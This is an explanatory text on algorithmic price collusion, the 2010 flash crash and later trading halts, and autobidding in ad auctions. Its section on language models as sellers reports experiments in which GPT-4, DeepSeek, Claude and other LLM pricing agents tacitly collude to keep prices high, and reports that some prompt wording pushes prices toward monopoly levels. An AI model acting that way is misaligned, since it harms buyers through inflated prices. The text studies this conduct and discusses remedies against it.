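IBM's market shows when such a scheme can hold. Suppose five sellers charge 0.5, and all of them switch permanently to the game-theoretic rule if anyone undercuts. A seller that keeps to the scheme earns 0.05 in every period. One that undercuts earns about 0.1625 once and 0.0125 from then on. Keeping to the scheme pays if

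$$\frac{0.05}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 0.1625 + \frac{0.0125\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which gives $\delta \geq 0.75$. With only two sellers, the same calculation gives $\delta \geq 0.5$. Collusion is therefore easier for sellers who are few and patient, and impossible for myopic ones, whose $\delta$ is zero.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether Q-learners find such schemes by themselves. Two programs sold similar but not identical products, chose among fifteen prices, and remembered only the previous period's prices. After training, they earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make compared with competition.

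The researchers then forced one of the trained programs to cut its price for a single period. Its rival responded by cutting its price too, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both programs gradually returned to their old prices, usually after five to seven periods. The rival's punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. When the researchers made the programs short-sighted or took away their memory, so that collusion could not work, prices came close to the competitive level. With three sellers, the programs captured 64 percent of the extra profit, and with four they captured 56 percent.

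The obvious objection was that training took too long. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than a year and a half for a shop that reprices every minute and over two thousand years for one that reprices daily. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem but noted that prices began to rise much earlier.

Other researchers doubted that the programs had learned to collude. Hadfield and Koh describe work suggesting that high prices may come from too little experimentation, since programs forced to try more prices move towards competition. They describe a similar learning bias in simulated securities trading. The choice of algorithm also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper of two sellers wins every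 buyer. When both sellers used UCB, an algorithm that favours options whose value is still uncertain, prices stayed near the ceiling. But of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended in the competitive range after ten million periods.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

The simulations did not show whether any of this happens in real markets. Software for setting petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this change to study the question in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

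The researchers had no list of the stations that had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from the prices. For each station, they looked for a date when its pricing changed abruptly in ways typical of such software. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available.

The researchers relied on adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters, because simply comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead. A station might adopt it just when its margins were about to rise for some other reason. A brand's decision to adopt the software makes adoption by each of its stations more likely, but should have little to do with local conditions around any one station.

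In an earlier working paper, Assad reports that adoption raised margins by 9 percent, but only at stations with local competition. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent when both did. A later summary from MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30 percent for places with two or three stations where all had adopted. These are increases in the margin, which is a small part of the pump price, so a 28 percent rise on a margin of ten cents a litre adds less than three cents.

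Margins rose only when both competitors used the software. If it had worked simply by estimating demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, but they did not. This suggests that the programs affected each other, which the IBM researchers had warned about.

The study does not show how the programs raised margins. They may have learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano's did, or they may have followed simple rules that happened to soften competition. Some stations may also be in the wrong group, because adoption was inferred. There was no direct evidence of wrongdoing by the fuel brands or the software firms.

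### Language models as sellers

The objection about training time mostly doesn't apply to large language models, because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into Calvano's two-seller market and told them in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. They did not tell the agents how demand worked or that their rival was also a program. Within 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level.

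How far prices rose above the competitive level depended on a few words in the prompt. When the prompt repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. Another version pointed out that a lower price usually means more sales, and it led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. Agents given the first version also confirmed this fact when asked, so the wording probably changed which considerations influenced their prices.

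Because a program can be reset, Fish and colleagues could also test motives in a way that is impossible with people. They returned to earlier points in their simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. When the agent chose again, it set substantially higher prices. The main finding also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

Real sellers differ from each other more than two copies of GPT-4 do. Keppo, Li and colleagues varied the sellers' patience, data, number and type in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), using agents built mainly on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

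| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

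Most of this fits the theory. A short-sighted seller has an incentive to undercut, and one that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably punish a price cut. The exception is that three sellers reached higher prices than two, although they took longer to do so. Differences in model size didn't help buyers either, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

Mixing models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. Lee ran markets with four sellers, each using the cheapest version of Claude, Gemini, GPT or DeepSeek with its reasoning turned down or off. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79 percent of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini 72 percent and DeepSeek 24 percent. GPT captured none, because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove buyers away. On average, mixed markets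 were no less collusive than single-model markets. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive. Lee's models were small, so stronger ones may behave differently.

Bichler and colleagues found that the same kind of language model could produce either high or competitive prices, depending on how a firm set it up. Agents that saw a full record of past prices, including their rival's, and chose a new price every period kept prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results and revised their plans every 25 or 50 periods drifted towards the competitive price when they faced each other. Further tests suggested that the difference in information mattered most, because hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices more than any other single change. However, results varied widely between runs.

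One of their tests resembles IBM's simulations of trial-and-error sellers. The language model's rival raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a period without one. IBM's myopic seller would have undercut such a rival, but the language model matched its price, so both kept selling and the rival kept raising its price. By period 21, both had reached the highest price allowed. This was a single run, but it shows that a more far-sighted seller can keep prices high by matching a rival instead of undercutting it.

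Firms have a reason to adopt these agents whatever happens to prices overall. Over 2,000 periods, the agents that worked from summaries earned 71 to 72 percent of total profits against four standard learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them. A pricing firm could advertise that figure within months, but it doesn't show what would happen to prices once every seller had bought the same product. The advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that used the rival's prices to work out what every alternative price would have earned.

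### Rules that reward price cuts

A marketplace can steer prices by showing cheaper sellers to more shoppers. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied this approach in 2023, and Keppo and colleagues mention it among proposals aimed at Q-learning sellers.

The strongest version of such a rule in IBM's market would send every buyer to the cheapest seller. The most expensive seller would then sell nothing, so no seller would ever gain by jumping back to a price of 0.5, and myopic sellers would undercut each other down to cost. The rule would affect patient sellers much less. A price cut would win the entire market, but the punishment would also be harsher because competitive profits would fall to zero, so the discount factor needed for collusion would rise only from 0.75 to 0.8.

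The marketplace's operator may not want such a rule. If it takes a fixed percentage of sales, it earns the most in IBM's market when everyone charges 0.5, the cartel's price. If sellers had production costs, the operator would earn the most at a price somewhat below the cartel's.

Regulators could instead change the agents' instructions or their profits. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with the cheaper model DeepSeek-V3.1. The prompt's wording had the same effect, but prices were lower. With the prompt that stressed profitability, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. Garra then tested three remedies.

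- A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not bring them down to the competitive level.
- Charging sellers for expected damages brought prices close to that level. The charge grew with the harm from overpricing.
- A new competitor that entered at random had the strongest effect, and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark.

In the economic model that inspired Garra's test, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel settles on, because the fine is the same however much the cartel overcharges. Damages can hold the price down because they make each further increase more expensive.

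Evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. Lee cites an experiment with other models in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not. A regulator would also have trouble checking prompts for harmful wording, since the phrases that raised prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment look harmless.

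### The RealPage case

The best-known legal case on pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In 2022, ProPublica reported that the software helped landlords set rents in a way that legal experts said could lead to cartel-like behaviour. Renters soon sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, and the US Justice Department filed its own lawsuit in August 2024.

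The central accusation was that landlords fed private data into a shared program, which used competitors' data to recommend rents to each landlord. In Calvano's experiment, by contrast, separate programs saw only public prices. The alleged data sharing was also easier to prosecute than tacit collusion, because US antitrust law generally requires an agreement.

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025. According to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), RealPage will stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents and stop training its models on data from active leases. It must also remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align prices between competitors, and a court-appointed monitor will check that it complies. The settlement included no damages (Rico, 2025) and no admission of wrongdoing (Justice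 Department, *Proposed Final Judgment*, 2025). The court approved it in May 2026, though MLex's headline describes the approval as final and its summary describes it as preliminary.

These terms steer the market by limiting information, and the experiments with language models give them some support. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, prices fell from 22 to 7 percent above the competitive level when one seller had less data than the other. But the settlement leaves public prices available, and those were enough for the programs in most of the simulations. Hiding public prices would hurt shoppers, who need them to compare offers.

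Lawyers disagree about how much will change. Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026) reports that the government told the court the deal fully resolved its concerns. In *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025), the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin told landlords that they could carry on mostly as before.

The renters' lawsuits ended with much larger sums. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Because the defendants settled, no trial established how much the software had raised rents.

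Some government cases continue. Five attorneys general, including those of New Jersey and Washington state, may still seek fines and court orders, but Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the private settlements bar them from claiming damages for residents. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

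### State laws and separate programs

States have also passed laws restricting shared pricing software. New York's law, signed in October 2025, bars landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several owners and recommends what to charge. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers all industries. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bans coercing anyone into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends.

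Neither law clearly covers two sellers whose separate programs learn to keep prices high without an agreement or shared data. Prosecutors have signalled that firms should not rely on this gap. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

Even with a broader law, it would be hard to decide whom to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices, and the sellers using Claude and DeepSeek charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. A penalty for the first firm to raise its price would have fallen on a seller that gained less than the rivals that followed it.

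## The flash crash of 2010 and the trading halts that followed

Programs on financial markets trade with each other many times a second, whereas online sellers compete over minutes or hours. Trouble can spread from one financial market to another before anyone can react. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in under five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. No news could explain either movement.

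### Thirteen minutes on 6 May

The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract that trades in Chicago and follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The owner of one E-mini gains or loses $50 for each point the index moves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. In September 2010, their staff published a joint reconstruction of the crash, which appears in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

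Traders were already nervous about the Greek debt crisis, according to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no minimum price and no schedule.

Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap E-minis and sold shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the share markets.

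The high-frequency traders soon held as many contracts as they were willing to, and began trading them among themselves. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, about half of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. By 2:45:28, buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. The E-mini had fallen nearly 5 percent in three and a half minutes, to 1,056 points. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

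At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains how it works. Many investors leave stop orders, which turn into orders to sell once the price falls to a set level, and one such sale can trigger the next. If a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six points, the exchange pauses trading. During the pause, traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then sets a new starting price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised, and by 2:55 it had returned to its pre-crash level.

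Some individual shares fared worse, because many of the firms that normally buy them had switched off their programs. Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 a minute later. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades.

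The timing suggests that the five-second pause ended the fall, but a change in the trade data could also have done so. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, found that reports of SPY trades reached the market later and later during the crash. Once the delay hit 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the feed may have caught up only because of the pause.

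### How an order can speed itself up

A program that sells a fixed share of trading volume is meant to sell slowly when the market is quiet and faster when it is busy. This works as long as high volume means there are many buyers. But volume also rises when fast traders trade the same contracts among themselves.

Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute for reasons of their own, and the program sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume. Each contract it sells then changes hands another $h$ times before somebody buys it to keep. If $V_t$ is the total volume in minute $t$, then

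$$V_t = 10{,}000 + 0.09\,(1+h)\,V_{t-1}.$$

As long as $0.09(1+h)$ is below 1, volume settles at $10{,}000 / (1 - 0.09(1+h))$.

| Times each contract is passed on ($h$) | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute | Minutes to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,989 | 989 | 76 |
| 5 | 21,739 | 1,957 | 38 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 9,000 | 8 |

The number of real buyers is the same in every row. If traders pass each contract on eleven times or more, volume never settles, and the program sells faster and faster until it has finished. Kyle (2014), in slides for *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, also argues that this kind of trading sped up the real order. The real program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute in its first 13 minutes.

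The joint report describes an earlier sale of similar size by the same company. Its traders entered some orders by hand and used programs that also took account of price and time, and they took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the whole sale took about twenty minutes. A program can easily sell a set share of trading volume, and a client can easily check that it did, but that share does not measure how much the selling disturbs the market.

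### The dispute over causes

The regulators blamed the large order and the already unsettled market. They did not name the seller, but CNNMoney (2010) reports that it was widely believed to be the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The company said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the E-mini that day and had not intended to disrupt the market.

Many people blamed high-frequency traders instead. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which covered more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 of these as high-frequency traders, based on how often they traded and how little they held. These traders accounted for 34 percent of volume on the three days before the crash and 29 percent on 6 May. Over the four days, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. The second-by-second link between their trading and price changes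 was the same during the crash as before it.

This finding does not rule out that the fast traders contributed to the crash. In the minutes before it, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy, many times what the fast traders would hold. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price fell further. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of the paper (2011) that the fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. Both versions can be right, because keeping a program's holdings small is sensible for its owner every day, and on most days the market works without the program holding more.

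A third explanation emerged in April 2015, when British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, or misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders he intended to cancel. His program kept four to six very large sell orders in the market, always at least three or four price steps above the best offer, so that others could see them but would rarely fill them.

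Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud in 2016, and agreed to pay more than $38 million in a separate civil case. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on 6 May, and those orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the market. He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention rather than prison because he had helped the government find other cheats, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

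The evidence that he caused the crash is weak. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues, who studied every change in the E-mini's visible orders to the millisecond, found that order imbalances as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They consider it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* adds that he did the same thing on many other days without a crash. That argument is less convincing, because orders that are harmless in a strong market could matter in a fragile one. Aldrich and colleagues accept that any of millions of actions that day, including his, might have triggered the crash.

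### Models and warnings

Simulations later reproduced the crash without spoofing or news. In Aldrich and colleagues' model, a large sell order in conditions like those of 6 May is enough to cause a crash. The risk of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up other people's offers to slower investors who trade on what shares are worth. Once the slower investors leave, prices can move far from any reasonable value.

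Mark Paddrik, Roy Hayes and colleagues (2012) used even simpler agents in a simulated E-mini market. Each agent belonged to one of the broad groups Kirilenko's team had identified and placed orders largely at random, at the speeds and price levels typical of its group. The model still produced a similar crash when a large seller joined, which suggests that the mix of speeds and holding limits matters more than clever strategies. But both teams built their models after the crash, so they knew what they had to reproduce.

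Nobody seems to have publicly forecast the flash crash, but economic theory had anticipated this type of event. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Huang and Wang in which being always ready to trade is costly, so firms prepare to absorb too little selling, and a sudden large sale can cause a crash without any bad news. The model could not predict when a crash would happen or how large it would be.

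In 2011 Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara reported that a measure of "order-flow toxicity" had been abnormally high for hours before the crash. The measure estimates how one-sided trading is, and so how likely firms that offer to trade with everyone are to lose money. If it worked, exchanges could use it to warn of crashes. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed the result in 2014, finding that the measure peaked only after the crash and mostly reflected high trading volume.

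### From pauses to price bands

US regulators had introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of 1987, when portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling futures as prices fell, had added to the selling. The flash crash was too small to trigger them, so in June 2010 the SEC approved pauses for single shares. If a large company's share price moved by 10 percent within five minutes, trading in that share stopped for five minutes. However, an absurd trade had to happen before a pause could begin.

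Limit up–limit down bands, which replaced these pauses from 2013, block such trades in advance. According to the LULD Plan, the exchanges' official description of the rules, the bands are

$$\text{reference price} \times (1 \pm \text{percentage}),$$

where the reference price is the average price of trades over the past five minutes. It changes only if the new average differs by at least 1 percent. For most of the day, the percentage is 5 for large companies and some funds (Tier 1) and 10 for nearly everything else (Tier 2), with wider bands for shares that cost $3 or less.

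A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If sellers push the lowest offer down to $23.75, trading stops for five minutes unless buyers take all the offers at that price or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds. If the share drifts down and averages $24 over five minutes, the bands move to $22.80 and $25.20. The bands would have prevented Accenture from trading for a cent because they limit how fast prices can fall, though they still allow large falls over time.

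Early results were mixed. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, compared the bands with the earlier pauses and found no fall in the number of trades that exchanges cancelled as clear errors. Pauses became less frequent for Tier 1 shares and more frequent for Tier 2.

### When the halts caused trouble: 24 August 2015

The trading pauses had their first big test on Monday, 24 August 2015, after share prices abroad fell sharply. There were 1,278 pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day, as Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) report in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, the New York Stock Exchange's review. More than 1,000 of them were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs) and similar products.

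An ETF holds a basket of shares, and investors can trade the fund like a share. Market makers, firms that constantly offer to buy and sell, normally keep its price close to the value of the basket. If the fund becomes cheaper than its basket, they buy the fund and sell the shares in it. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to trade them.

That morning they often could not. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints a summary by SEC staff, reports that by 9:35, five minutes after trading began, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. On volatile days, people at the exchange help set the first price, which takes time. Trading in other shares was paused. Some market-making programs also had safety checks that treated extreme prices as faulty data and shut the programs down. For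 exchange-traded products, the quantity on offer near the current price was more than 90 percent below normal in the opening minutes. Falling prices also triggered investors' stop orders, which sold at whatever price was available.

The bands then slowed the recovery. In 2015 they were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, so a fund in Tier 1 could fall by 10 percent before a pause but could later rise by only 5 percent before another. Suppose a fund starts at $100 and reopens after each pause at the edge of its band. It falls to $90 and then to $81. If it recovers after 9:45, it has to pause for five minutes at each of $85.05, $89.30, $93.77 and $98.46. Over 60 percent of the day's pauses happened while prices were rising. Browne (2015), an ETF trader who wrote to the SEC about that day, says that limits on the price at which a fund could reopen also slowed the recovery.

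The market-wide safeguard failed for a different reason. By then, it was supposed to stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell by 7 percent. SPY fell by 7.8 percent, but the official index fell by only 5.2 percent because it used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on their home exchange. Even so, market makers told the New York Stock Exchange that they had held back partly because they feared a halt would leave them stuck with what they had bought.

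People disagreed about the main cause, mostly in line with their interests. Browne, whose business was ETF trading, blamed the New York Stock Exchange's slow opening. The exchange called it a secondary factor at most, and pointed to QQQ, a large fund that also fell far below the value of the stocks it held, even though they had all opened on time. ICI, the fund industry's association, argued that halting trading had worked but that the exchanges' uncoordinated rules for reopening had not. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* notes that 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no trading pause, so the design of ETFs in general can't explain the trouble.

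The exchanges changed the rules in response.

- If a share has no opening trade, its first reference price is now the previous day's close, according to the SEC. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis in which this change would remove 80 to 90 percent of needless pauses.
- A further amendment, approved in January 2017, set common procedures for reopening after a pause. Markets Media expected it to reduce repeated pauses and to stop trading from restarting before new bands were in place.
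- The bands are no longer twice as wide in the morning, though they still double for Tier 1 shares in the last 25 minutes of the day.
- The exchanges later proposed moving nearly all exchange-traded products to the narrower Tier 1 bands, as an amendment to the LULD Plan explains. Browne had asked for the opposite, since wider bands would mean fewer pauses.

A different remedy is to oblige some traders to keep buying when others leave. The E-mini market has no such rule, but the New York Stock Exchange imposes one on a single market maker for each stock. The exchange reports that these firms committed about six times their usual capital at the opening on 24 August. In Browne's survey of fund managers, trading firms and other clients, 68 percent wanted obligations for high-frequency traders and market makers. Such firms would expect something in return, and Browne combined his proposal with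 better incentives for market makers.

### Halts in 2020 and 2026

Trading halts can interrupt a chain reaction between programs, but they do little to stop prices from falling on bad news. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the US market-wide safeguard paused trading on four days. On three of them, the S&P 500 closed lower than it had been when the pause began.

South Korea had a similar experience in 2026. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, falls by 8 percent, does so again at 15 percent, and closes for the day at 20 percent. The halt on 26 June was the fifth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). On 28 July, the exchange began by temporarily restricting program trading, a measure called a "sidecar", but the index kept falling and reached the 8 percent limit soon after 10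 a.m., according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The index fell by more than 8 percent again the next day, and The Korea Times reported an eighth halt.

News reports attributed these falls to oil prices, interest rates and doubts about the technology industry's spending on AI. If investors thought Korean chip makers were worth less, a halt could only delay the fall. These cases are therefore weak evidence of whether halts would stop another flash crash, in which prices fall without such a reason. They also don't show how much further prices would have fallen without the halts.

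### The race for speed

After a halt, exchanges usually restart trading with an auction that collects orders for a while and then carries them out together at a single price. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges trade this way all day, with an auction perhaps every tenth of a second, to end a costly race for speed.

Suppose a market maker offers to sell SPY at $110.00. The E-mini jumps in Chicago, and SPY is now worth $110.05. The market maker tries to cancel its offer while five equally fast rivals try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so the cancellation arrives first only one time in six. Otherwise a rival buys at $110.00, and the market maker loses five cents a share. To cover such losses, the market maker has to charge all investors a little more. Kirilenko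 and colleagues found signs of this kind of trading in the E-mini, where high-frequency traders bought an unusually large share of the last contracts offered at a price just before the price rose.

Each firm gains by becoming slightly faster than the others, but if all six speed up equally, each still has a one in six chance of being first. The IBM researchers expected the same kind of race among booksellers' pricing programs. On financial markets, one company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and the New York area, which cut the round trip from 16 to 13 thousandths of a second. Budish and his co-authors found that price gaps between the E-mini and SPY typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

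With an auction every tenth of a second, being a ten-thousandth of a second faster helps only if the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which happens one time in a thousand. If the market maker's old offer is still there, the five rivals have to compete for it on price instead of speed, which pushes the price up to about $110.05.

Fast traders reply that their speed already benefits investors, because a market maker that can update its offers quickly can charge less. They also say that batch auctions would make hedging harder, since a firm that buys SPY in one auction would not know the price at which it could sell E-minis in another. Some expect that traders would still race, but to act at the last moment before each auction. The one-in-a-thousand calculation answers much of this last objection, but hedging would still be a problem unless several markets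 held their auctions at the same time.

Exchanges have their own reason to resist switching, because they earn money from the race by selling faster data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. An exchange that switched alone would give up some of this income and might lose trades to its competitors. IEX, a trading venue that delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, met opposition when it applied to become a full exchange. Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and the trading firm Citadel objected that the delay would make IEX's prices out of date, but the SEC approved the application in 2016.

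Batch auctions might have reduced the rapid passing of contracts between traders on 6 May 2010, and so slowed the large order, but they would not have provided buyers for its 75,000 contracts. Few exchanges have adopted them for the whole trading day. Taiwan's stock exchange, which used to hold an auction every five seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

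## Advertising auctions and the long-term cost of short-term revenue

When somebody searches the web for running shoes, the search engine holds an auction among shoe sellers to decide which ads to show. Every search triggers a new auction, which makes bidding by hand impractical, so advertisers use programs to bid for them. According to *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026), automated bidding is now the most common way to manage an advertising campaign. The company that runs the auction often provides the bidding program as well.

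### One search, two shops

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. If shop A offers $2.00 for a click and shop B offers $1.60, A wins and pays $1.60. A's best bid is what a click is worth to it, because its bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays. Bidding less could only make A miss clicks worth more than their price, and bidding more could only make it overpay.

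A search engine that charges per click also has to consider how likely people are to click. In internal slides that became evidence in an antitrust case, Google ranks ads by a score that it calls "Long Term Value":

$$\text{score} = \text{bid} \times \text{predicted click rate} - \text{blindness cost}.$$

The blindness cost represents the income Google loses later because people who see ads learn to ignore them. Suppose both shops' ads have a click rate of 5 percent and a blindness cost of 2 cents. A scores $10 - 2 = 8$ cents and B scores $8 - 2 = 6$. A pays the lowest price that still beats B, which is $(6 + 2)/0.05$ cents, or $1.60. If B drops out, A pays only $2/0.05$ cents, or $0.40, the price at which its score reaches zero. An ad with a $1.00 bid per click and a 1 percent click rate scores below zero, so Google does not show it even if the space stays empty.

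Google repeats this for each position on the page, a format called the generalised second-price auction (GSP). With several positions, bidding its true value is no longer always best for an advertiser.

### Programs with a return target

Advertisers used to set a bid for each group of keywords. Now many of them give a program a goal and a limit, such as "win as many sales as possible, but get back at least three dollars for every dollar spent". Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by researchers at Google, write the limit as

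$$\text{total value won} \geq \tau \times \text{total spending},$$

where $\tau$ (tau) is the return target.

A program with such a target may buy ads at a loss, which a profit-maximiser would not do. Suppose $\tau = 1$, and the program can buy one ad worth $10 for $4 and another worth $10 for $14. A profit-maximiser buys only the first. The program with the target buys both, because $20 of value for $18 still meets the target. To do this in a second-price auction, it bids each ad's value times the same multiplier, here a little over 1.4. This rule is optimal for the program if it finds the right multiplier, which it does by raising its bids when its return is above the target and lowering them when it is below. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) notes that a multiplier of 1 always gives the highest profit but is usually the wrong choice for a program with a return target.

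In 2019 Gagan Aggarwal, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru and Aranyak Mehta proved that when all bidders use such programs, the equilibrium can deliver as little as half the best possible total value, but never less. For example, two searches might have these values to two advertisers.

| | Search 1 | Search 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to A | $100 | $1 |
| Worth to B | nothing | $100 |

The best outcome gives search 1 to A and search 2 to B, for a total value of $200. Suppose both have a return target of 1, A's multiplier is 110 and B's is 1. A gets search 1 for nothing, since nobody else wants it. On search 2, A bids $110 against B's $100, so A wins and pays $100. It has spent $100 and won $101 of value, which meets its target. B can't outbid A without missing its own target, because it would have to pay $110 for something worth $100. This equilibrium has a total value of $101, so the price of anarchy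 is almost 2.

The platform collects $100 in this outcome. In the better outcome it would collect at most $100, because A would still pay nothing for search 1 and B would never pay more than $100 for search 2. A team judged on revenue would therefore have no reason to fix the problem.

The proof that the loss can't exceed half is short when every target is 1. Suppose the wrong advertiser wins some ad. The advertiser that should have won it bid at least its true value, so the winner paid at least that much. Since no program spends more than the value it wins, the total value won is at least what the ads won by the wrong advertisers would have been worth to the advertisers that should have won them. The total is also at least the value of the ads that went to the right advertisers. Those two amounts add up to the best possible total, so the equilibrium reaches at least half of it.

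### Getting above half

A platform can raise this floor if it knows what ads are worth to advertisers. One method adds a bonus of $c$ times an ad's value to each bid, which lowers the worst-case price of anarchy to

$$\frac{c+2}{c+1}.$$

With $c = 1$ this is 1.5. In the example, B's bid on search 2 would then count as $200 and A's bonus would be only $1, so A would have to pay $199 to win, which it could not afford. Rough estimates of the values also help. If each estimate is always between 80 and 100 percent of the true value, the right bonuses combined with minimum prices lower the bound to about 1.11. Platforms often have such estimates because their models predict clicks and sales. But a platform that knows what a click is worth to an advertiser can also use that knowledge to charge the advertiser more.

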